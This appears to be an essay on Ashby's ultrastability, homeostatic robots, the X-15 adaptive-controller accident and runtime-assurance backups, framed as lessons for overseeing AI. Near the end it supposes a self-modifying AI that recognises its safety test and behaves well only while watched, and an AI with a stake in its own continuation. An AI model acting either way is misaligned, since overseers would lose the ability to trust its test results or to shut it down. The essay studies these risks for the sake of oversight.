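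Ashby defended random search in person while he was still working on DAMS, when he presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference in New York on 20 March 1952. At the ten Macy conferences, held from 1946 to 1953, the founders of cybernetics argued with specialists from other fields. Ashby's most persistent critic was Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had written one of the founding papers of cybernetics with Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth.

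Bigelow criticized Ashby's remedy as well as the homeostat. Malapi-Nelson reports that when Ashby said environments often consist of parts that are separable for a time, Bigelow replied that such independence sounded fine in mathematics but did not exist in the real world. Bigelow also doubted that finding a stable setting counted as learning. He said that if someone keeps banging a box with a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom, the bearing will fall through, and by Ashby's standard the box has learned something. Walter Pitts, a pioneer of neural network theory, thought the homeostat was "a bit better than that".

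In his journal, Ashby recorded a further objection from Bigelow, who had been "very insistent" that random searching had no virtue compared with systematic searching. At the meeting, Ashby told the zoologist Evelyn Hutchinson that some sort of random trial was necessary, and that observers had described it in organisms from *Paramecium* upwards. When another participant suggested that organisms must have other methods, Ashby answered that he knew of none.

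That reply does not answer Bigelow's point, because a method can be common in nature without being a good one. Ashby later set an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that supports Bigelow. He asked how many cards a person must examine, on average, to find a particular one in a shuffled pack of 52. The answer is 26.5 if the person goes through the pack in order, and 52 if they put each card back and reshuffle before drawing again. Systematic search is therefore about twice as fast, but halving a search of billions of centuries still leaves it impractically long.

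The homeostat was less random than the argument suggested. Its random settings stayed fixed once Ashby had wired them in, and each switch went through them in order. At the meeting he objected when someone called the machine "randomly operated". *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives a more careful account, in which the table of random numbers is a source of variety and the relay is a tap that lets new values into the machine while a magnet is out of bounds and stops them when it returns. On this account, the random numbers supply candidates and the relay selects among them. Bigelow was right that randomness doesn't help with selection, but Ashby could fairly answer that the machine still needs a source of candidates, since a machine obeying fixed rules cannot increase the variety of its own states.

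### Requisite variety and the cost of selection

Ashby defines variety as the number of distinguishable states in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which gives it in bits. His law of requisite variety limits how far any regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and the regulator has R possible responses, and that different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. In bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses.

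If an overseer has two responses to a system that can go wrong in eight ways, there will be at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the overseer can achieve it for at most two of the eight faults.

Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a short guide to the book, simplifies the law to a requirement that the controller have at least as many responses as the situation has states. This leaves out the condition about outcomes, which matters a great deal for oversight. An off switch is a single response that leads to the same outcome, a stopped machine, whatever the fault. An overseer with only an off switch can guard a very complicated system if stopping is safe and happens in time, but loses all the useful work the system would have done. The law becomes restrictive when the overseer wants the system to keep working, because different faults then need different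 corrections.

The overseer also has to know which correction to make. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby related his law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove. If the channel carries little information, the overseer can remove only a little error, however well they use that information.

A veto seems to avoid this difficulty. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes "regulation by vetoer", in which the regulator receives only a good or bad signal. It keeps changing while the signal is bad and stays as it is while the signal is good. The homeostat's relay works this way, and so would a safety test that an edited program either passed or failed. The vetoer needs no understanding of the system it governs. This fits Ashby's advice, in the same book, that an observer of a very large system should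 give up trying to know all of it and aim for enough partial knowledge to serve the practical purpose.

The less a vetoer knows, the more trials it needs. The homeostat's switches have 390,625 combinations, so identifying one takes log₂ 390,625, or about 18.6 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict supplies one bit if both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. If only one combination works, the first verdict will almost certainly be a fail, so it supplies about 0.00005 of a bit on average. Someone who could ask whether the right combination was in a given half of the list would need only 19 answers. Testing one combination at a time takes an average of 390,625 trials if combinations are drawn at random, or about 195,000 if they are tried in order. At two and a half seconds each, the random trials would take about eleven days.

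The actual homeostat had an easier task because many of its settings were stable. If a fraction g of the settings is acceptable, finding one requires log₂(1/g) bits of selection and takes 1/g random trials on average. With g = ¼, that is two bits and four trials, and each further bit doubles the average number of trials.

Separate subsystems shorten the search because each trial gives more results. If each of the four switches could settle independently and had its own sensor, a failure on one switch would rule out 15,625 combinations, and no switch would need more than 25 steps. A more informative signal also helps. In the children's game "hot or cold", which *An Introduction to Cybernetics* uses as an example of regulation, a blindfolded player finds a hidden object because the others say whether he is getting warmer. Gradient-based training of neural networks also uses a signal about which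 way to move.

All these figures assume that the system survives its failures. Suppose that each wrong setting has a probability h of doing irreversible harm. The chance that the search reaches an acceptable setting before any such harm is

g / (g + h − gh).

With h at one in a hundred, the chance of success is about 97 per cent if a quarter of the settings are acceptable, about 50 per cent if one in a hundred is, and about 1 in 3,900 if only one of the 390,625 is. A simple overseer can therefore guard a complex system, but it may need many trials and must be able to withstand the failed ones. A designer can reduce the number of trials needed by making more of the settings acceptable, or can run the trials where a failure does no harm.

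### The four questions put to a larger machine

A larger machine needs several essential variables, each with its own limits. Ashby noted in his journal, as summarised on ashby.info, that adaptation can be progressive only if there is more than one essential variable. An overall verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on a large AI system would not allow progressive adaptation, because it would not show that nine out of ten parts were already satisfactory. Somebody also has to decide where one part ends and the next begins, which was hardly an issue with four magnets.

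The sensors have to report on the parts separately, and the people watching need a wide channel too. According to an entry on DAMS in ashby.info's index, the channel from the step-functions to the observer must be broad if the observer is to see much variety in the machine's behaviour. Better reporting shortens the search but does not protect against a sudden lethal change.

The slow loop should change only the part that is at fault, but neither machine had a good way of finding it. When Ashby returned to the project and planned a second version, he wrote that his artificial brain "must concentrate on selection", according to ashby.info's *Other Index 4½*.

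The separation between the two loops is also harder to maintain. The homeostat's magnets could not alter its relays, but the neon tubes in DAMS both carried the machine's ordinary signals and divided it into parts, so the activity that needed regulating could also change the divisions. Ashby noted that the tubes' critical states did not do the same job as those of the homeostat's relays, and he sketched another version of the machine that separated the limits of the essential variables from the step-functions.

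## A simulated robot with reversed sensors, and who sets the limits

Few engineers took up Ashby's scheme after DAMS. In 2006, Di Paolo told students at the University of Sussex that there were still not many ultrastable robots. He had simulated one in 2000, bringing Ashby's idea into artificial life, a field that studies living processes by modelling them. The robot steered towards lights, and it recovered that ability after he swapped its left and right sensors.

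The homeostat's only task was to keep its magnets near the centre, so it succeeded whenever they stayed there. Di Paolo wanted his robot to reach lights, but its slow loop regulated the activity levels of its own neurons. His experiment therefore bears on whether keeping one quantity within limits secures a different one, a problem that anyone overseeing an AI system will have.

### Swapping the sensors

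Psychologists had long studied how people and animals adjust to an inverted field of vision. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo gave the same problem to a simulated robot controlled by a network of artificial neurons. He fixed a range of activity for the neurons in advance. While a neuron stayed within the range, its incoming connections kept their strengths. If it became too active or too quiet, those connections changed until its activity returned to the range.

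In Ashby's terms, the activity levels were the essential variables and the connection strengths were the parameters. The fast loop ran from the light through the sensors, neurons and motors to the robot's position, which determined how much light reached the sensors.

Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to set the details of the network. This kind of program scores a population of candidate designs, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the process over many generations. Robots scored higher for approaching a long series of lights and for keeping their neurons within range. No robot's sensors were reversed during evolution.

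He then swapped the sensors, and the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases this pushed their neurons out of range, so the connections began to change, and after "long periods of maladaptation" the robots approached lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

Like the homeostat's trial with the glass fibre, this is good evidence that a slow loop can repair a fault nobody prepared it for. The long delay did not matter because nothing in the simulation could hurt the robot while it drove the wrong way. It was also unclear why the repair worked. Moioli and colleagues (2008) noted that Di Paolo himself had called for further investigation. By then, however, other researchers had used similar mechanisms in legged robots and found them more stable and better at resisting disturbances.

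### How the neurons can settle while the robot goes wrong

The robot can recover only if its neurons leave their range when it stops reaching lights, because that starts the slow loop. The neurons must also stay out of range until the robot is reaching lights again, or the slow loop stops too early.

Evolution had favoured robots that reached lights and kept their neurons in range at the same time, under normal conditions. It had not selected for either link directly, and it left open what the neurons would do when a robot failed. Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo later called the links "contingent" in *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation* (2008), because they evolve in some robots and not in others. Some high-scoring robots kept their neurons in range even when they could no longer approach lights. With swapped sensors, such a robot could drive away from one lamp after another without its slow loop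 ever acting.

One of Di Paolo's lecture diagrams suggests why this can happen. In what Di Paolo labels the realistic case, only the environment affects the essential variables. The kitten's nervous system cannot cool its skin directly, so it has to move the kitten away from the fire. But the robot's essential variables belong to the same neurons that steer it. Because those neurons act on one another, they can keep each other's activity within range wherever the robot is. The slow loop then has nothing to correct, even when the robot is far from any lamp.

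Biological neurons raise a similar difficulty. Many adjust their own properties to keep their average activity moderate, but Stolting and Beer (2025) note in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties* that a circuit often needs more than reasonable activity levels to produce behaviour. Suppose two neurons drive an animal's left and right legs, and each is active half the time. The animal walks if they take turns and hops or falls over if they fire together, but each neuron's average activity is the same in both cases.

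The range need not be related to the task. In an earlier model of preference, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) gave a robot's network two separate regions of acceptable activity and used evolution to link them with two different behaviours. The network could therefore be within limits during either behaviour, so an engineer who inspected only the limits would not learn what the robot was going to do.

### Scoring the robot in the dark

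In a 2008 study, Iizuka and Di Paolo tried to build the missing link by rewarding robots whose neurons left their range when there was no light. Each robot had a round body, two motors, four light sensors and a controller with eight neurons, each connected to all the others. In half of its trials, eight distant lamps appeared one after another for 1,000 units of time each. The other trials were just as long but in complete darkness.

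In slightly simplified notation, the score was

F = ζsh + (1 − ζ)s̄u.

Here s is the share of time the robot spends near a lamp, s̄ is its average, h is the average share of neurons within range in the light, and u is the average share out of range in the dark. The weight ζ sets how much the light and dark trials each count. With ζ = 1, the dark trials don't affect the score, which rewards only the combination that Di Paolo rewarded in 2000.

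Two robots might both spend 80 per cent of their time near the lamps, with 90 per cent of their neurons in range. In the dark, 90 per cent of the first robot's neurons are still in range, so u = 0.1, while 90 per cent of the second robot's neurons leave their range, so u = 0.9. With ζ = 1 both robots score 0.72, so selection favours neither. With ζ = 0.5 the first scores 0.40 and the second still scores 0.72. Because the second term includes the factor s̄, a robot can't earn points through instability alone and must also reach lamps when there are some.

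Iizuka and Di Paolo also changed the neurons so that darkness would disturb them. A neuron's firing rate z lies between 0 and 1, and its connections change only when z falls below a threshold γ, which evolution could set anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Without any input, the firing rate settles at

z = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵝ),

where β is the neuron's resting level. With β = 0 this gives z = 0.5, so a neuron without input counts as healthy whatever threshold evolution chooses. With β = −5 it gives about 0.007, which is below almost any threshold. If γ = 0.4, such a neuron needs an input of about 4.6, from the sensors or from other neurons, to get back into range.

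The slow loop changes the weight w of a connection at the rate

η(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂/γ) while z₂ is below γ,

and leaves it alone otherwise. Here z₁ is the firing rate of the neuron that sends the signal and z₂ that of the neuron that receives it. Evolution sets η, which may be positive or negative, separately for each connection. With γ = 0.4, η = 0.5, z₁ = 0.2 and z₂ = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.3 per unit of time.

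A weight w that kept rising would normally get stuck at its maximum. To prevent this, Iizuka and Di Paolo made the connection's strength proportional to sin w, so that a steadily rising weight carries the connection through its whole range and back again. At a rate of 0.3, one full cycle takes about 21 units of time. The robot's connections therefore drift in directions set by evolution, whereas the homeostat jumped between random values. Each neuron changes only the connections leading into it. This gives every part its own sensor, as Ashby's divided systems required, although the sensor monitors the neuron rather than the robot's progress towards the lamp.

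Iizuka and Di Paolo compared the extended design (β = −5, ζ = 0.5) with two controls, one with neither the lowered resting level nor the dark trials and one with only the dark trials. They evolved each version ten times for 4,000 generations. The controls' average scores levelled off at about 0.2 and 0.3, and the extended robots scored clearly higher. The comparison with the first control is not quite fair, because a score with ζ = 1 measures something different from a score with ζ = 0.5. However, the second control used the same formula as the extended robots and still scored lower. This fits the arithmetic of the resting level, since rewarding neurons for leaving their range in the dark does little good if darkness leaves them inside it.

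In the next test, the best robot from each run started with 100 different sets of random connections. The control robots sometimes learned to approach lamps but often failed, and their neurons stayed mostly within range either way. The extended robots' neurons tended to be in range when the robot reached lamps and out of range when it did not.

Finally, Iizuka and Di Paolo swapped the sensors of robots that had already adapted to their random starting connections. They counted a recovery if the robot approached at least ten lamps in a row before the 300th lamp. All ten extended robots recovered with high probability. In one recorded run, they swapped the sensors at the 13th lamp and swapped them back at the 30th. The robot adapted again after the second swap, which the robots of 2000 had not done.

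These results show that designers can strengthen the link between internal stability and behaviour. They are weaker evidence of how quickly a robot adapts, because it could go the wrong way for most of 300,000 units of time and still count as a success.

The dark trials also represent only one kind of failure. They work for swapped sensors because a robot that drives away from a lamp receives less and less light, as if it were entering darkness. A robot that circled the lamp at 25 units would fail the task, which required it to come within 20, but the light would still be 80 per cent as strong as at 20 units. Its neurons might well stay in range, and nothing in its evolution would have selected against that.

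### Whose limits are they?

Some critics think a better link would leave the scheme's main fault in place. In *Life after Ashby* (2010), Tom Froese and John Stewart argued that the designer or observer of an ultrastable system chooses which variables count as essential, so the system has no norms of its own. If it leaves the limits somebody set for it, it fails only by that person's standard.

The criticism comes from the enactive approach, which holds that cognition grows out of the way living things maintain themselves. Its model is the cell, which continually produces the membrane and other parts that make it a cell. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this process autopoiesis. If the cell's chemistry moves too far from what this production requires, the cell soon ceases to exist. Its limits therefore follow from its own organisation, and no observer has to supply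 them.

Ashby would have had to accept much of this for the homeostat, since he had shown that moving its critical states would make the same machine seek a different goal. The criticism applies even more plainly to the robot. Di Paolo chose the original range of activity. In the later version evolution set the threshold, but only within bounds that Iizuka and Di Paolo had chosen and using a score they had written. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, make the same criticism of these and similar robots. They write that the designers imposed homeostasis "from the outside-in", by labelling arbitrary values homeostatic, and that the robots' own operation was never exposed to the consequences of what they did. A robot that performed poorly left no descendants, but its own operation was unaffected. They propose instead a neural network that is vulnerable to the results of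 its own activity.

The critics draw different conclusions about Ashby. Stefano Franchi, who published simulations of the homeostat in 2013, read the machine as a thought experiment about life as fundamentally heteronomous, meaning governed from outside. In this view, organisms are passive and act only when disturbed. Froese, in *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, accepted that reading of the homeostat but rejected the theory of life. He thought the same heteronomy lay at the core of computational approaches to the mind and explained why they had failed to produce lifelike agents. Matthew Egbert, in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, replied to Franchi that living things must work to stay within their limits. He also argued that Ashby was studying adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it,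 so Ashby's results neither support nor contradict modern theories of autonomy.

Egbert's distinction seems right, and it makes the dispute less damaging to Ashby. An account of how a system gets back within its limits can be correct without explaining where the limits came from. Ashby attributed the limits to natural selection in animals and to the builder in machines.

The longest reply to Froese and Stewart, Bich and Arnellos's *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* (2012), defends the theory of autopoiesis rather than Ashby. Bich and Arnellos object to reading the theory as a descendant of Ashby's because the two start from different assumptions and address different problems. They even call the two "radically incompatible". If so, Ashby's difficulties with norms are not evidence against autopoiesis, but they remain difficulties for anyone who wants ultrastability to explain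 what matters to an organism.

Kristina Šekrst defends Ashby on this point in the more recent *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, answering earlier critics who complained that cybernetics reduced purpose to outward behaviour. She argues that essential variables already provide internal norms, because crossing one of their thresholds makes the system reorganise itself whatever the external conditions. On her account, an organism follows criteria of viability that lie within it.

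This works for the kitten but not for the robot. The robot's threshold is inside the robot, as the relay was inside the homeostat, but a threshold can be inside a system without coming from it. Imagining a change to the limit shows the difference. If somebody altered a kitten's nerves so that it retreated only at 200°C, the kitten would burn, because heat would still damage its tissues at the old temperature. If somebody lowered the robot's γ from 0.4 to 0.2, the new limit would not conflict with any underlying one. The robot might reach fewer lamps, but that would matter only to the people who wanted it to reach them.

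Šekrst's own account allows for this distinction. She defines norms as constraints that trigger reorganisation when violated, and treats autopoiesis as the organisation that generates those constraints. The robot has norms under that definition, but not if having norms requires generating them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "having a norm" means responding to a limit or being the source of it.

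### Why an overseer may want limits from outside

None of this work was about overseeing AI, and its standard of success partly reverses for that purpose. Froese and Stewart wanted to know what makes an organism's goals its own. An ultrastable machine maintains whatever limits its builder chooses, which is a defect in a theory of life. But an overseer usually wants a system to stay within limits that other people have set for other people's benefit, so the same property is useful in a safety device.

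Giving an AI system norms in the enactive sense could even make it harder to oversee. Froese, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *From autopoiesis to self-optimization*, list precariousness among the concepts that the enactive approach has drawn from autopoiesis. A precarious system is one that would fall apart if it stopped maintaining itself. A precarious AI would therefore have a stake in its own continuation, and its overseers might need to switch it off. Organisms may also have to change what they regulate. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, describe health as a capacity for adaptive change rather than as stability and balance. That view is sensible for a body, but letting an AI system revise its own limits would take from its overseers the one part of the arrangement they control.

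The critics are still right that a limit chosen from outside has no guaranteed connection with the thing it is supposed to protect. Physics connects the kitten's skin temperature with its survival, but the robot's neurons had only the connection with its task that its evolution happened to produce. A safety test score is more like the robot's neurons, because people choose it hoping it will change with the harm they care about.

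It is natural to check such a score on systems that behave well and confirm that they pass. This is the equivalent of the robots' trials in the light, and it leaves out the more informative half of the evidence. Suppose a share g of a system's possible settings produce good behaviour, a share q of those good settings keep the guarded variable within its limits, and a share r of the bad settings do so too. If the slow loop draws settings at random and keeps the first that stays within the limits, the chance that it ends with good behaviour is

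gq / (gq + (1 − g)r).

With g = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the outcome depends mainly on r:

| Share of bad settings that stay within the limits (r) | Chance that the slow loop ends with good behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 per cent |
| 0.1 | 50 per cent |
| 0.01 | 91 per cent |

In the first row, the slow loop does no better than a single random draw, even though nine out of ten good settings pass. Making every good setting pass would raise the middle figure only from 50 to 53 per cent. Letting fewer bad settings pass helps far more, and overseers can work on this by checking whether their tests catch systems they know to be unsafe.

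The robot also shows that protecting the limits from tampering is not enough. Its threshold, the rates at which its connections changed and the rule that changed them were fixed throughout its life, but its neurons could still stay within range by acting on one another, without the robot approaching a lamp. Similarly, a self-modifying AI might come to recognise its safety test and behave well only while the test was running. Its score would stay within the limits, and auditors would find the test, the limits and the restoring code intact.

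## Flight control: the X-15 accident and fixed backup controllers

Aeronautical engineers had tried two-level regulation decades before Di Paolo's robot simulations, in conditions where a wrong setting could kill someone. In the 1960s NASA and the US Air Force fitted one of their three X-15 rocket planes with a controller that adjusted its own settings in flight. The plane flew 65 times with this controller. On the last flight it broke up, and its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams, died.

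Engineers who want to use a controller they cannot fully check can now add a slow loop that switches the system to a simple controller, checked in advance, when danger approaches. The loop does this instead of searching for better settings.

### How the MH-96 tuned itself

An aircraft steers by moving its control surfaces against the air, so the same movement has much more effect in dense air than in thin air. The X-15 flew through both in a flight of about twelve minutes. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records dynamic pressures, which measure the force of the oncoming air, from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot.

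The MH-96, the adaptive controller that Honeywell built for the third X-15, had a fast loop that damped the aircraft's motion. It converted the position of the pilot's stick into a desired rate of rotation, measured the actual rate, and moved the tail surfaces to reduce the difference. In simplified form,

δ = k(r* − r),

where r* is the desired rate, r is the measured rate, δ is the deflection of the surface and k is the gain. With k = 0.5, an error of 4 degrees per second moves the surface by 2 degrees. On the other two X-15s, the pilot selected the gains.

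The slow loop adjusted the gain, k. A higher gain makes the aircraft follow the stick more closely, but too high a gain makes the surfaces overcorrect and the system oscillate. A device called the gain changer monitored the size of the oscillation, A, at the frequencies where instability was likely to appear. It lowered k when A rose above a preset level, A₀, and raised k when A was below it.

In Ashby's terms, A was the essential variable, A₀ its limit and k the parameter. The definition of a self-adaptive system that NASA used is close to his, since such a system changes its parameters through "an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment". The comparison is still an analogy, and the MH-96 differed from the homeostat in two ways. It had a signal that showed which way to move the gain, so it needed no random search. Its gain changer also kept raising the gain until the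 oscillation reached its limit, whereas Ashby's slow loop makes no changes while the essential variable is within its limits. This made the handling consistent, but the aircraft flew close to instability by design.

The MH-96 worked well for most of the programme, and NASA considered the aircraft fitted with it superior to the other two for flights out of the atmosphere. On a simulator, it kept the X-15 flyable after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown the aircraft unaided. Backup circuits and the adjustable gain compensated for failed electronic components so well that pilots generally did not notice the failures. An overseer who watches only the behaviour of such a system will therefore not learn that it has become less able to absorb further failures.

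The weakest part was the sensor. A was only a sign of instability, and turbulence, electrical noise and abrupt stick movements could also change it, making the gain changer cut the gain just when the pilot needed it.

The opposite error, setting the gain too high, was more dangerous. Large or rapid commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation. The fast loop could therefore keep the sensor from detecting the oscillation, even though it could not rewrite the sensor. The gain changer then raised the gain past the point of instability, and the oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. After that, the surfaces lagged behind their commands and the oscillation sustained itself. Pitch and roll shared the same tail surfaces, so a problem in one could use up the control available for the other. On two flights the aircraft briefly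 became uncontrollable in roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Adams's X-15 dropped from its B-52 carrier aircraft at 10:30:07, at 45,000 feet. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip began to arc a minute later, disturbing the X-15's electrical system for almost three minutes. The probe was operating on a high-altitude flight for the first time, and managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not class it as critical to the flight.

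Two malfunction lights came on, and Adams reported them. He switched his main attitude instrument to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally, and began a planned manoeuvre, rocking the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon. The rocking became two or three times larger than planned, according to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*. The nose then began to drift to the right. At the peak of the flight, about 266,000 feet up, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off its heading.

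At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for its tail to work. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he did this, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. He also seems to have responded to the attitude instrument as if it were in its normal mode. Twenty seconds later the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape". At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

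He came out of the spin upside down, at 118,000 feet, in a dive at 4.7 times the speed of sound. NASA judged that he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But at 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into the self-sustaining oscillation, driving the surfaces back and forth at full speed while the air thickened around the aircraft. Seventeen seconds later the X-15 began to break up, less than five minutes after launch. (The biography gives ten minutes and 35 seconds, which does not fit the recorded times.)

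*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The accident has therefore become the standard warning about such systems. A photograph caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report attributing the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

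That explains the end of the flight better than the beginning. Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the system. They also list the system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing probe, and they think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared.

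The MH-96 may also have done some harm earlier. It engaged the small rockets based on the level of its own gain, which electrical noise could lower. This could explain why, as Barshi and colleagues report, the rockets worked only intermittently while Adams was rocking the wings.

Investigators have disagreed about Adams's part in the accident. The accident board blamed the drift on distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo, and considered his cockpit instruments accurate. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put more weight on failures of the electrical power, flight controls and instruments, which in their view shaped his decisions.

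The ground controllers could have acted as a further slow loop, since they could abort the mission, but they had no display of the aircraft's heading. NASA added one after the accident. The missing display is only part of the explanation, because the controllers had other signs of trouble. Their telemetry had become erratic and disagreed with the radar, and one of them had reported that the pilot seemed to have a control problem.

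Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how the controller and the aircraft together might have caused the crash, and whether a modern adaptive controller would have prevented it. In a 2008 conference version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they had modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, so that a full deflection of 30 degrees had the effect of 6. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive while the gains oscillated. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller that accounted for the actuators' limits, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

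This is good evidence that the MH-96 could not cope with a fault of that kind. It is weaker evidence about the 1967 accident, because the 80 per cent loss was an assumption and the simulation reproduced neither the excessive wing-rocking nor the recovery from the spin. The simulation also replaced Adams with a simple automatic controller, which left out his workload and the ambiguous display. Dydek and colleagues nevertheless wrote that all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with today's controllers, a claim that one simulated fault cannot support.

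NASA has since returned to adaptive control more cautiously. According to VanZwieten (2017), engineers designed the adaptive component of NASA's heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, to have minimal effect unless conditions are extreme.

### Handing over instead of searching

The MH-96 did not switch itself off when its adjustments failed. Adams could have switched it off, but only by remembering to do so during an emergency. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed an arrangement called Simplex that makes the handover automatic. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, traces Simplex to a paper he published in 2001 and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

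Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly, but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item. They then check that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

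Controlling a machine is harder because a monitor often cannot determine whether a command is correct. Under Simplex, it only has to check whether the command would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller could still stabilise. If so, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a poor one. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated control software and a second controller based on the older 747's. The sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the second controller can handle.

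The X-15 broke up seventeen seconds after it began to oscillate, so an autopilot in a real aircraft may have very little time for the random search that Ashby imagined. Simplex needs no search because it has only one replacement controller, which engineers have verified.

Simplex works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between the two controllers. The simple controller must also run in time and work correctly under every fault the engineers have assumed. The MH-96 had a weakness similar to the one the first condition rules out, because large commands passing through the system could mask the signal its gain changer relied on.

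Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a separate component, the shield, which either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses. Engineers compute the shield before learning starts, from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment.

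The computation treats safety as a game. The environment makes a move, the system replies, and the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The shield allows only moves after which the system can still avoid losing, whatever the environment does. Because the shield depends on the environment and not on the learner's inner workings, it stays valid while the learner changes, which makes the method attractive for self-modifying AI. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the learned policy as a black box.

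### How early the backup must take over

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal is detectable. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a rate b stops after a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, it needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 m first and needs 50 m in all.

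| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance with half a second's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 105 m |

No limit on distance alone is right for every speed. Suppose an overseer applies the brakes whenever the car comes within 10 m of an obstacle. At 20 m/s, the car covers those 10 m during the delay and hits the obstacle at full speed. A 50 m limit would work at 20 m/s, but it would be too late at 30 m/s and needlessly early at 10 m/s.

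The trigger therefore has to depend on the whole state of the car. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and, ignoring the delay for the moment, define

h = d − v²/(2b).

This is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. The safe set contains every state where h is at least zero, so that the backup can still prevent a collision. It is smaller than the set of states in which no collision has happened yet. For example, a car 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s has not hit it, but h = −10, so even full braking can't stop the car in time.

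Full braking keeps the car inside the safe set because the distance d and the stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant. A Simplex monitor can therefore leave the complex controller in charge while h is positive and switch to full braking just before h reaches zero.

A filter corrects commands gradually instead of waiting for the last moment. It requires every command to satisfy the barrier condition

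dh/dt ≥ −a h(x),

where x is the state of the system and a is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. If the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e⁻ᵃᵗ, so a margin that starts positive never reaches zero.

For the car, dh/dt = −v − vu/b, where u is its acceleration. The condition then becomes

u ≤ b(ah/v − 1).

With a = 0.5 per second, a filter would limit a car travelling at 20 m/s as follows.

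| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 (no speeding up) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A driver who is already braking hard enough will not notice the filter. With a larger *a*, the car would keep its speed for longer and then brake more sharply.

All of this depends on the value of b. On an icy road where the brakes can slow the car at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 m to stop. A monitor still set for 5 m/s² would begin braking at 40 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at more than 15 m/s. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the simplified model to be conservative, so that it covers everything that could happen in the real environment.

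### Runtime assurance in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now use "runtime assurance" as the general name for monitoring a controller in operation and intervening when necessary. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents it as a way to use advanced controllers sooner, because methods for verifying these controllers lag years or decades behind their development. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), a filter changes the main controller's commands only when safety requires it.

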